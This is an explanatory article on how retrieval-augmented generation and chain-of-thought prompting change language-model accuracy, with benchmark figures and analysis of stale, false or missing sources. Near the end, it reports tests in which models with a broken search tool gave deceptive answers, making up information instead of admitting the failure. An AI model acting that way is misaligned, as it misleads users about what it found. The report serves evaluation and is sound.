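# Retrieval-augmented generation and chain-of-thought prompting: what they improve and why they do not guarantee correct output

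## How language models write, and what a guarantee would mean

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and chain-of-thought prompting are techniques for getting more accurate answers from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A RAG system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Both techniques lower error rates, often by a lot, but they don't guarantee a correct answer, largely because of how these models produce text.

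### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the prefix "So long and thanks for". With the candidates cut down to four, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. It repeats this process until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole stretch of text is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" had a probability of about 0.34.

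The network produces a raw score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Dividing every score by a number called the temperature beforehand adjusts these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one evens it out. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. An operator can also remove chance by always taking the most likely token, so that the same context always produces the same text. This is useful for testing, but the text can still be wrong.

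Each round of this loop uses only the text so far and the model's weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training has set. The program never compares the sentence it is building with the world, so it runs the same way whether the sentence is true or false.

Training is what ties a model's output to the truth. In the main stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and its weights are adjusted at each position to make the token that actually came next more probable. (The quantity minimised is the negative logarithm of that probability.) OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement in this text is labelled true or false. Much of what people write is true, though, so the likely continuation is often true as well. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should be by far the most likely next token,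 and "Darwin" the most likely after that. Later stages of training reward responses that people prefer, or answers that match a known solution. These comparisons improve the weights, but they end before a user asks a new question.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, gives a small example of what happens when training leaves no answer much more likely than the others. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

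Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, however the model generates text. In their view, writing token by token has no more statistical significance than the fact that people speak one word at a time. They also note that a model that always writes "I don't know" uses the same token-by-token loop and never states a falsehood. The loop therefore does not make errors inevitable, but it has no step that would catch them.

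### Memory and context

A model's parametric memory is what it can reproduce from its weights alone, without reading any document. This memory is large but uneven, and it stops at the training cutoff. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model with a cutoff of September 2023 that is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers Tokyo, 2021, which was correct at the cutoff but is out of date when the question is asked.

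The other source is the context, which is all the text the model can read while it writes. This includes the user's question, any passages a search has supplied, and the model's own output so far. It usually also includes standing instructions from the company that runs the service. Jurafsky and Martin put those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words. Changing the context changes the probabilities the model computes, but not its weights.

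### What counts as a hallucination

"Hallucination" is the common name for a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Researchers define the term differently, so their numbers don't all measure the same thing.

OpenAI uses "hallucination" for plausible but false statements. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also count fluent text that external evidence does not support, which can include true statements. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, add logical contradiction. Bang and colleagues narrow the term to output that is inconsistent with the training data or the context. They treat falsity as a separate problem, "factuality", which has to be judged against an outside authority. On their definition, the Tokyo answer is false but not a hallucination, because it is consistent with both the training data and the context.

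Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the term's meaning changed. It began in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. It then moved to summarisation, where even a true fact could count as a hallucination if it was missing from the article. Later it spread to falsehood in general. In their example, a model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct.

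They would require researchers to state three things in every study: the reference used to judge claims, the part of that reference available to the model, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Without this information, they argue, it is unclear what a claimed 40% reduction in hallucinations measures. This matters for retrieval because a system given poor passages can get better at sticking to them without becoming more accurate. A study that scores agreement with the passages would still record an improvement.

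### Correct, grounded, valid

An answer is correct if it is true of the world or is the right solution to the given problem. For example, "Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature" is correct regardless of what text the model was trained on or given.

A statement is grounded if the passage it relies on supports it. Bang and colleagues give an example in which the model's context contains a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. When asked where the document places the Games, the model answers "Paris". That is where they took place, but the document does not support it. "Mars" would have been grounded, but false as a statement about the Games. Which answer is better depends on whether the user wants a summary of the document or the actual location of the Games.

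A reasoning step is valid if it follows from the question and the steps before it. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, gives an example about Albert Einstein's death. If earlier steps establish that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, a step giving the year of death as 1965 is invalid, because 1879 plus 76 is 1955. A valid step can still be false if an earlier step is wrong. If the reasoning starts from a birth year of 1889, the same addition gives 1965, so the step is valid even though the year is wrong.

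Invalid reasoning can also produce a correct answer. Asked to simplify 16/64, a pupil strikes out both 6s and gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. A teacher who graded only the first answer would give full marks. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) raises the same concern about tests of language models, that scoring only final answers cannot distinguish a system that reliably builds correct steps from one that exploits shortcuts.

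### Three strengths of guarantee

A guarantee here means an assurance, with stated conditions, that covers outputs nobody has seen yet. It can come in three strengths.

1. Unconditional: every output is correct.
2. Conditional: every output is correct if certain named conditions hold.
3. Statistical: for inputs of a stated kind, the chance of an error is at most a stated figure.

An unconditional guarantee of correct output is out of reach, in any useful form, for a system that answers open questions, and formal results exist on the limits of error-free generation. A model that always writes "I don't know" meets the weaker guarantee of never stating a falsehood, but it is no help to the user. Any assurance about errors therefore needs to include the abstention rate, which is how often the system declines to answer.

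A conditional guarantee can hold without exception and still have little practical value. For example, if a passage is true and an answer restates it accurately, the answer is true. This guarantee is useful only if someone can establish that both conditions hold for a particular answer with less work than checking the answer directly.

A statistical guarantee limits a system's error rate but does not ensure that any particular answer is correct. A 5% limit, for example, allows 50 wrong answers in a thousand without identifying them. But there are methods for establishing such a limit even when no one understands why the system errs.

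Most studies of language models report a measured error rate, which is different from all of these. A measured rate describes how one system did on a particular set of questions that it has already answered, and even as a description it needs careful reading. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gave the right answer about equally often, 24% and 22% of the time. But o4-mini almost never abstained and was wrong on 75% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%. When the newer model did answer, it was right a little under half the time, compared with about a quarter for the older one.

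Predicting future answers from a measured error rate requires an inference, and the simplest case is a perfect score. Suppose a system answers 300 test questions and makes no errors. Its true error rate might be zero, or it might be low enough that no mistake appeared in 300 questions. If the true rate is *p*, and errors on different questions are independent, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1%, this is about 0.049, so a system that errs once in a hundred questions would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. Any higher error rate makes a perfect score less likely. The usual conclusion is therefore that, with 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 1%.

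A shortcut for calculating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no complications. Bringing the limit down to one error in a thousand takes 3,000 questions without a mistake, and one in ten thousand takes 30,000. It would not be very surprising for a service with a true error rate just under 1% to get through its test without a mistake, but at a million questions a day it could give nearly 10,000 wrong answers daily.

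The 1% figure also holds only for questions drawn the same way as the 300. If those came from a school history syllabus, the result supports no figure for tax law. It also doesn't limit the error rate on each topic within the syllabus. A system could fail half the time on a topic that makes up one question in a hundred and still have an overall error rate of 0.5%. The figure also assumes that the graders noticed every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical harms, advises readers who see "zero events" reported to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the graders of the 300 answers would catch only half of all mistakes, the limit doubles to about 2%.

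This dependence on similar inputs also causes problems in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audits decision models whose confidence scores are used to make guarantees about error. One model was about equally accurate on two sets of items (0.886 and 0.893), so accuracy alone would not have revealed a problem. But its confidence scores ranked the new items differently, and a guarantee meant to fail in at most 5% of draws failed in 6.1% and 10.9% of them.

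### What the two techniques change

Retrieval and chain-of-thought prompting both add to the text the model conditions its answer on. Without either, the model samples its answer from P(answer | question), the probability of each possible answer given the question. With retrieval, it samples from P(answer | question, passages). With a chain of thought, it samples from P(answer | question, steps), after sampling the steps in the same way. Neither method changes the model's weights or how it samples tokens.

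The thesis to test is that each technique changes what the model conditions on, and so shifts the probabilities, without adding a check on the result. Liu and colleagues describe retrieval in a similar way. They class it among the methods that change what the model can see, and put external verifiers in a different class. They also credit retrieval with reducing hallucinations substantially, which is compatible with the thesis because a shift in probability can be very large.

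Text added to the context can make either a correct or a wrong answer more likely. If the context includes the Swedish Academy's announcement, "Fosse" becomes a much more likely answer to the question of who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. A page that wrongly names Haruki Murakami would tend to make "Murakami" more likely in the same way. Written reasoning steps can also have either effect. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 makes the correct answer more likely, while cancelling the 2s in 12/24 makes a wrong answer more likely.

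Each technique has an implicit conditional guarantee. With retrieval, the answer is correct if the collection holds a true passage that settles the question, the search finds it, and the model writes what the passage supports. With a chain of thought, the answer is correct if the starting points are true, every step is valid, and the final answer is the one the steps lead to. Both arguments are logically valid, but it takes evidence to establish how often their conditions hold and whether anyone can tell when they do not.

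## Retrieval augmentation: how it works and what it improves

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a Wikipedia search system to a small language model and trained the two together. They wanted to avoid two weaknesses of parametric memory, the knowledge stored in a model's weights: it is hard to revise, and nobody can trace a model's statement to its source. With a collection of written passages, an editor can revise the text and a reader can look up the source.

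### The 2020 system

The collection was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Lewis and colleagues split every article into 100-word passages, 21 million in total. A neural network called an encoder turned each passage into an embedding, a list of more than 700 numbers, with texts on similar subjects getting similar embeddings. The encoder did this once, before the system received any questions, and the resulting index needed about 100 gigabytes of memory.

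When a question comes in, a second encoder turns it into an embedding of the same length. The system scores each passage against the question by taking the inner product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. With embeddings of only two numbers, a question at (2, 1) would score 6 with a passage at (3, 0) and 2 with a passage at (0, 2). Earlier training adjusted both encoders so that questions score highly with passages that contain their answers.

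The program uses an approximate search because calculating 21 million inner products for every question would be slow. This search checks a small part of the index and usually finds the best matches. The program keeps the highest-scoring passages, five or ten during training and up to 50 in the tests. It then joins each one to the question and passes the combined text to the generator, a language model called BART with about 400 million weights.

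Lewis and colleagues trained the system on pairs of questions and answers, without labels showing which passages to retrieve. If a passage made the right answer more probable, training raised that passage's score for that question. Training changed only the question encoder and the generator. The passage embeddings stayed fixed because repeatedly recomputing all 21 million would have taken too much computation.

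With this method, the generator can still ignore the passages it receives. In early experiments on tasks such as story writing, the retriever sometimes "collapsed" and fetched the same passages for every input. The generator then learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than BART alone.

### How passages change the probability of an answer

Lewis and colleagues built two versions of the system. The simpler one, RAG-Sequence, calculates the probability of an answer as follows:

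p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer and *z* is a retrieved passage. The term p(z|x) is the weight the retriever gives to a passage, calculated by applying softmax to the inner products, just as a language model turns scores into token probabilities. The term p(y|x,z) is the probability that the generator writes the answer when it has the question and that one passage in its context. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The system multiplies the two terms for each retrieved passage and adds up the results (Σ). The total is approximate (≈) because it covers only the top passages out of 21 million.

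Suppose the retriever returns two passages. One states the answer, and with it in the context the generator writes the correct answer with probability 0.9. The other is on the same subject but doesn't contain the answer, so the generator mostly has to guess and is right with probability 0.2. If the passage with the answer has a weight of 0.7 and the other has 0.3, the probability of a correct answer is

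0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

If the retriever swaps the weights, the probability becomes

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

Both cases use the same passages, generator and question. Changing only the ranking takes the system from being right about two times in three to being wrong more than half the time. Even a small change in the scores can do this, since weights of 0.7 and 0.3 correspond to inner products that differ by only about 0.85.

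The result is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the probability under the best passage. Even if the retriever put all its weight on the right passage, this system would be wrong one time in ten. The formula also has no term for whether a passage is true, so if the favoured passage is out of date, the answer with probability 0.9 is wrong.

The other version, RAG-Token, takes the weighted average again at every token, so different passages can supply different parts of one sentence. Lewis and colleagues gave it the word "Hemingway" and had it write a clue for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One retrieved passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*. Each passage strongly influenced the first token of the title it mentioned, but its influence then faded. To find out why, the researchers gave BART the opening "The Sun" without any passages, and it completed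 the title from its weights. The finished clue therefore mixed retrieved text with parametric memory, and its wording did not show which parts came from which source.

### What the 2020 system improved

The main tests used short factual questions, and a system scored only if its answer exactly matched an accepted one. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RAG-Sequence scored 44.5. The best model without retrieval, a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion weights, scored 36.6. The RAG system had 626 million trainable weights, and a T5 model of roughly that size scored 28.9. This size comparison slightly favors RAG because its index held another 15 billion numbers, but those numbers needed no further training and anyone could replace them.

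Most of the advantage seems to have come from the search. An earlier system that used the same kind of retriever but copied its answers directly from the passages had already scored 41.5. Generating the answer added another three points, partly because a generator can use a passage that hints at the answer without stating it. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, RAG was still right 11.8% of the time, while a system that copies would have scored zero. But RAG gave those correct answers without a passage that stated them, and in the other 88% of such cases it did not give the right answer.

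Lewis and colleagues also asked people to judge longer text. Evaluators saw 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!* clues, one from RAG and one from BART alone, and chose the more factual of the two, defined as the one that trusted outside sources could corroborate. RAG did much better, winning 42.7% of the comparisons to BART's 7.1%, but the evaluators judged neither clue factual in 17.7% of pairs. They judged both factual in 11.7% (the paper's main text says 17%, which doesn't match its table) and reached no majority in the rest.

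The cleanest experiment changed only the document collection. The researchers listed 82 positions, such as President of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked the same model who held each position, giving it a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other to search.

| Copy of Wikipedia | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
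| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Since the weights were identical throughout, the difference must come from the passages. This is strong evidence that an operator can update a system's answers without retraining the model, which is the main practical benefit of retrieval. But if nobody updates the collection, the answers become outdated. With a collection two years old, the system was wrong about the current leader on 96% of these questions, and even with the right collection it missed about three in ten.

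### Today's pipeline

Few current systems train the retriever and the language model together. Most leave the model as it is and put the retrieved passages into its prompt, which also works for commercial models whose weights the operator can't change. Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, surveys the many variations. A typical system goes through these stages:

1. **Chunking.** A program splits the documents into passages. Short passages are easier to match to a specific question but can lose information the reader needs. For example, a chunk that opens with "His debut novel" may not say whose novel it was. Some newer systems use much longer chunks, because current models can read far more text at once than BART could.
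2. **Query rewriting.** A model may rephrase the user's question or split it into simpler ones. "Where was Yoko Ono's husband born?" becomes a search for the husband and then a search for the birthplace.
3. **Search.** The retriever looks for passages by matching words, by comparing embeddings, or both.
4. **Reranking.** A slower model reads the question together with each of the best candidates and puts them in a new order.
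5. **Generation.** The program pastes the top passages into the prompt, usually with an instruction to rely on them, and the language model writes its answer.

Word matching and embeddings fail in different ways, which is why systems combine them. The standard word-matching method, BM25, scores a passage higher the more of the query's words it contains, with rare words counting for more. It handles names and serial numbers well but can miss a passage that words the same idea differently. Embeddings catch paraphrases but can fail to distinguish similar names. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their trained retriever with BM25, the score on a development set of Natural Questions fell from 44.0 to 31.8. On FEVER, a fact-checking test whose claims mostly concern named people and things, BM25 did slightly better (75.1% against 74.5%).

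Reciprocal rank fusion is a common way to merge two ranked lists. The system gives each passage a score of 1/(60 + its rank) in each list, then adds the two scores. A passage that ranks first by word matching and tenth by embeddings gets 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.0307. One that ranks third in both gets 2/63, or about 0.0317, so it places higher in the merged list. The method favors passages that rank well in both searches, and it avoids comparing the searches' original scores, which are on different scales.

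Reranking is more accurate than embedding search because the reranker processes the question and the passage together, whereas an embedding summarises the passage before the question is known. Reranking is far too slow to run on millions of passages, so systems apply it only to the candidates that the embedding search returns. If that search misses a relevant passage, reranking can't recover it.

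When all *k* passages are pasted into one prompt, the model samples from p(y|x, z₁, …, z_k) instead of averaging over answers that each rest on one passage. This lets it combine facts from several documents. But engineers can no longer inspect explicit weights like 0.7 and 0.3, because how much each passage counts depends on the model's internal computation. Details that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the documents, can also matter. Sharma cites work on medical question answering in which document order affected how certain the output was.

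Many chat services let the model itself decide when to search and what to search for, often several times for one question. The search tool adds its results to the context, and the model continues writing.

### Why rare facts gain most

A model needs retrieval most for facts that seldom appeared in its training text. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured this with PopQA, 14,000 questions about people, places and works of widely varying fame. They generated the questions from a database, using templates such as "Who was the director of [subject]?", and measured fame by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

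Without retrieval, GPT-3, then one of the strongest models available, answered about 35% of the questions correctly. It was more accurate on questions about more famous subjects. Larger models did much better than small ones on well-known subjects, but only slightly better on obscure ones. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right, and a model with 6 billion weights got about 15%.

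The likely reason is that models learn facts through repetition. Thousands of web pages mention who directed a famous film, and each mention during training pushes the weights towards the right name. A fact that appears on one or two pages barely affects them. A retriever needs only one page with the fact, if the search can find it. A model of 2.7 billion weights with retrieved text beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular questions. Word matching also did better than embeddings on the most obscure subjects, although embeddings did better overall.

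Retrieval helped little on well-known subjects and sometimes made answers worse. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 only the top-ranked passage and sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly only with the passage, only without it, both ways or neither way. They also recorded how often the passage contained the answer.

| GPT-3's result | Share of questions | Top passage contained the answer |
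|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both ways | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval therefore corrected 17% of the answers but changed another 10% from right to wrong. A user who saw only the net gain of 7 points would not know about the new errors.

Calculations from the table also show that retrieval improved accuracy only when the search found the answer. For about 42% of the questions, the top passage contained the answer, and retrieval raised accuracy from about 51% to 84%. For the remaining 58%, it lowered accuracy from about 22% to 10%, because the irrelevant passages misled the model on questions it could have answered from memory. Even when the passage contained the answer, GPT-3 got about one question in six wrong.

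One remedy is to search only when it is likely to help. Mallen and colleagues set a popularity threshold for each type of question and turned retrieval off above it. Their best version used both retrieved passages and passages the model had written itself, and reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points better than any method that treated all questions alike. But because the threshold is based on averages, the model may not have the right answer in its weights for a particular famous person, and the search may fail for a particular obscure one.

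The exact percentages don't carry over to current products, because GPT-3 is an old model and reading only one passage is a weak form of retrieval. The pattern still helps explain later results, since the gain from search should depend on how much a model can already answer without it.

### Gains in recent systems

SimpleQA is an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with one answer that should not change over time. *SimpleQA*, an online summary of the test, reports that two trainers had to agree on every answer and estimates that about 3% of the questions are still flawed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking, the company's main reasoning model in August 2025, answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly without web access. The older GPT-4o answered 44% correctly and 52% incorrectly.

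Search makes the test much easier. Tavily, a company that sells web search for AI systems, reports 93.3% accuracy using retrieved web pages. If 3% of the questions are flawed, a perfect system might score about 97%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. High scores also need some caution because the questions are public, and a search can find a copy of the test with its answers. This raises the score without showing that the system would find other facts.

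For this reason SimpleQA is now more useful for measuring memory than retrieval. Google maintains a revised set called SimpleQA Verified, which the research organisation Epoch AI also runs on new models. In August 2026 Epoch AI began instructing models not to abstain and retired its earlier scores, as its *SimpleQA Verified* explains. This makes it easier to compare what models can recall, but the test can't show whether a model would have declined to answer when it should.

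A fair test of what search adds has the same model answer the same questions with and without it. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) reports such a test, run in August 2026 on four current models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. You.com's search raised their accuracy by 34.2 to 76.4 percentage points. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from almost 48 points to less than 6.

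This convergence suggests that once a model reads competently, its accuracy on such questions depends mostly on what the search returns. It also means that all four models would tend to fail together if the service returned a bad page. The gain from search still depends on the questions, and would have been close to zero if the test had covered only facts that every model could recall.

Google's FACTS suite shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report one score for factual questions without any tools and another for questions with a search tool. These are some of the results, in percentages of correct answers:

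| Model | Parametric (no tools) | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |

The table's two columns use different questions, so the differences between them don't measure how much search helped. Those differences are 52 points for GPT-5 mini and less than one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both in favor of search. The parametric set asks for single facts from Wikipedia, such as who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all answered wrongly without search.

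The search set is harder in other ways. One question asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers at the 1960 Olympics, so a system has to identify all three, find each birth year and add them up. The researchers also removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Both sets exclude questions that were easy for certain models, so neither resembles an ordinary mix of questions.

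Cheng and colleagues give one comparison with and without search on the same questions. While building the search set, they tried two-step questions on older Gemini models, which scored 30% without search and 38% with it. That 8-point gain is far smaller than any in Braintrust's test. A single search often fails on a two-step question because the question's words may not appear on the page with the answer. For example, the answer to "Where was Yoko Ono's spouse born?" is on John Lennon's page, but his name isn't in the question.

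The suite also separates wrong answers from abstentions. On the search questions, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer 4.4% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 16.9%. When they answered, they were right 87.6% and 88.2% of the time, respectively. None of the fifteen models reached 90% on the questions it attempted, so even strong models with a search engine gave wrong answers when they could have abstained. These models are about a year old and the questions are deliberately difficult, so the results don't represent everyday use in late 2026.

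OpenAI has tested longer answers with web browsing switched on and off. It took prompts from two public tests: LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or particular objects, and FActScore, which asks for short biographies. Another model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them against the web. The error rate is the share of claims that were wrong. For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* give these rates:

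| Test | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing removed about a third of the errors on broad concepts and almost three quarters of those in biographies. This fits what Mallen and colleagues found, since biographies are full of dates and places that few pages mention. Browsing helped the weakest models a great deal. FActScore error rates were as high as 37.7% among the seven models OpenAI tested without browsing, but no higher than 5.7% among the five it tested with browsing.

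These rates partly measure agreement with the web, because the model and the grader both browse and may read the same page. If that page is wrong, the grader will mark the false claim as true.

Errors were more common in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* tested the same models, with browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. For gpt-5-thinking, the newer model, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major error, compared with 12.7% and 22.0% for o3. But gpt-5-thinking's error rate was still more than four times its rate on the public tests. People who checked the automatic grader used for these conversations agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain.

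Later models have improved further. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that with browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used a more demanding test, based on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors in these conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this way of choosing conversations should make error rates much higher than in normal use.

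### The argument from retrieval to a correct answer

The three conditions of retrieval's implicit guarantee apply only when the search succeeds. A guarantee that covers every answer a system gives needs a fourth condition for when the search fails.

1. **The collection holds a true, current answer.** In the experiment with world leaders, the older copy of Wikipedia failed this condition for every position whose holder had changed. Lewis and colleagues themselves wrote that no outside source is likely to be entirely factual.
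2. **The retriever finds it.** On FEVER, their system ranked a passage from a relevant article first in 71% of cases and had one among its top ten in 90%. Finding the right article is also easier than finding the right passage in it.
3. **The model writes what the passage supports and nothing else.** One part of the FACTS suite gives models a document and tells them to use only that. The best score among the fifteen models was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
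4. **If the collection lacks the answer or the search misses it, the model abstains.** Lewis and colleagues tried giving their system an empty "null document" to choose when no passage was useful, but this did not improve its performance and they left it out.

If all four premises hold, every answer the system gives is correct. Abstention can greatly reduce the number of wrong answers. Suppose the collection holds the answer for 95% of questions, the search finds it in 95% of those cases, and the model then reports it accurately 95% of the time. The system gives a correct, supported answer to about 86% of questions. For nearly 10%, it has no passage with the answer. If it abstains on all of those, it answers about 4.5% of questions wrongly. If it guesses instead, it could be wrong on as many as 14%.

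Retrieving a true passage may not be enough, because the search can also return a false one. If the model repeats the false passage, its answer is grounded in a retrieved passage but wrong. The argument must therefore assume more about retrieval, namely that the model receives the true passage and no false one that contradicts it, or else assume that the model can tell them apart.

To test whether models abstain when retrieval fails, OpenAI breaks the search tool. In one test, the model gets a question that requires browsing, but every attempt to browse returns an error. A trustworthy system would report the problem. In 2025, o3 gave a deceptive response in 61% of these cases, for instance by making up the information, and gpt-5-thinking did so in 11%. The rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking was 9.1%. In a similar test in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that search was unavailable ten times as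 often as GPT-6 Astra. A failed search is easiest to recognise when it returns an error message. The model gets no such warning when a search returns a plausible page about the wrong person.

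## When the source is wrong or the search misses it

The argument for retrieval first assumes that the collection holds a true, current answer and that the retriever finds it. But the collection can contain a false answer, an outdated one, no answer at all, or sources that disagree. A chatbot's answer may read just as smoothly in all four cases.

### False sources

False passages mislead some models more than others. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) tested two older OpenAI models on questions they could mostly answer from memory, adding documents with factual errors. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 93% to 9%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 96% to 71%. The benchmark's standard prompt even warns that the documents may contain errors.

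Newer models are probably better at resisting false documents, as the gap between these two models suggests. But a model resists a false document by comparing it with what it learned in training, and it has learned little about rare or recent facts, for which people most need retrieval. In another version of the test, the researchers turned the documents into a graph of facts and told GPT-4o-mini to answer using only the graph. It detected errors in about 63% of cases but answered no questions correctly.

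On the open web, false claims often circulate before anyone corrects them. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims then spreading online, on subjects including wars and royal feuds. Several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact checks. The web may have held no correction before then. Since the fact checks were online afterwards, the later errors must have come from the search or from how the model used the results.

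Text planted on the open web can also reach users' answers through retrieval, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes.

People who don't ask a chatbot mostly search the same web themselves. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard in August 2026, chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had people research political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search, and both groups' knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount. Chatbots may therefore be a reasonable substitute for searching, but they could still often be wrong.

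### Outdated sources

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results of a 2026 benchmark. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

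The models were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or failed to reflect changes to a policy or figure. These errors matter most when someone asks about their rights or entitlements.

Other testers have found the same kind of error. Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes a chatbot that gave the threshold for declaring donations to parties as £7,500, months after it had risen to £11,180. When the consumer group Which? asked about tracing lost pensions, ChatGPT recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Both answers had once been correct, so a reader who checked them could have found a genuine source that supported them.

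An outdated answer can come from an old page or from the model's own weights, and the answer alone doesn't show which. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) isolates the page's effect by counting only questions that the model answers correctly without retrieval. Outdated documents led the model to answer some of these questions wrongly even when the prompt was neutral, and more of them when the prompt told it to follow the documents. In another experiment, the researchers kept the documents the same and changed only the date for which the answer had to be right. The same passage can support a correct answer for one date and a wrong one for another, so checking the passage for internal consistency won't find the problem.

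### Silent and divided sources

When a collection contains nothing on the question, a typical search still returns something. A retriever set to fetch the ten best passages fetches ten, however poor they are. An operator can require a minimum score, but a passage about the wrong person may score as highly as one about the right person. The system then depends on the model to detect that the passages lack the answer and abstain, but models often answer anyway.

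Audits by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, suggest that chatbots became less willing to abstain. NewsGuard asks chatbots about claims known to be false and counts a failure when a bot repeats the claim or declines to debunk it. The failure rate fell from 49% to 35% in the year to August 2025, but the earlier figure included many refusals. In 2025 the bots answered every prompt, so all the failures were false answers.

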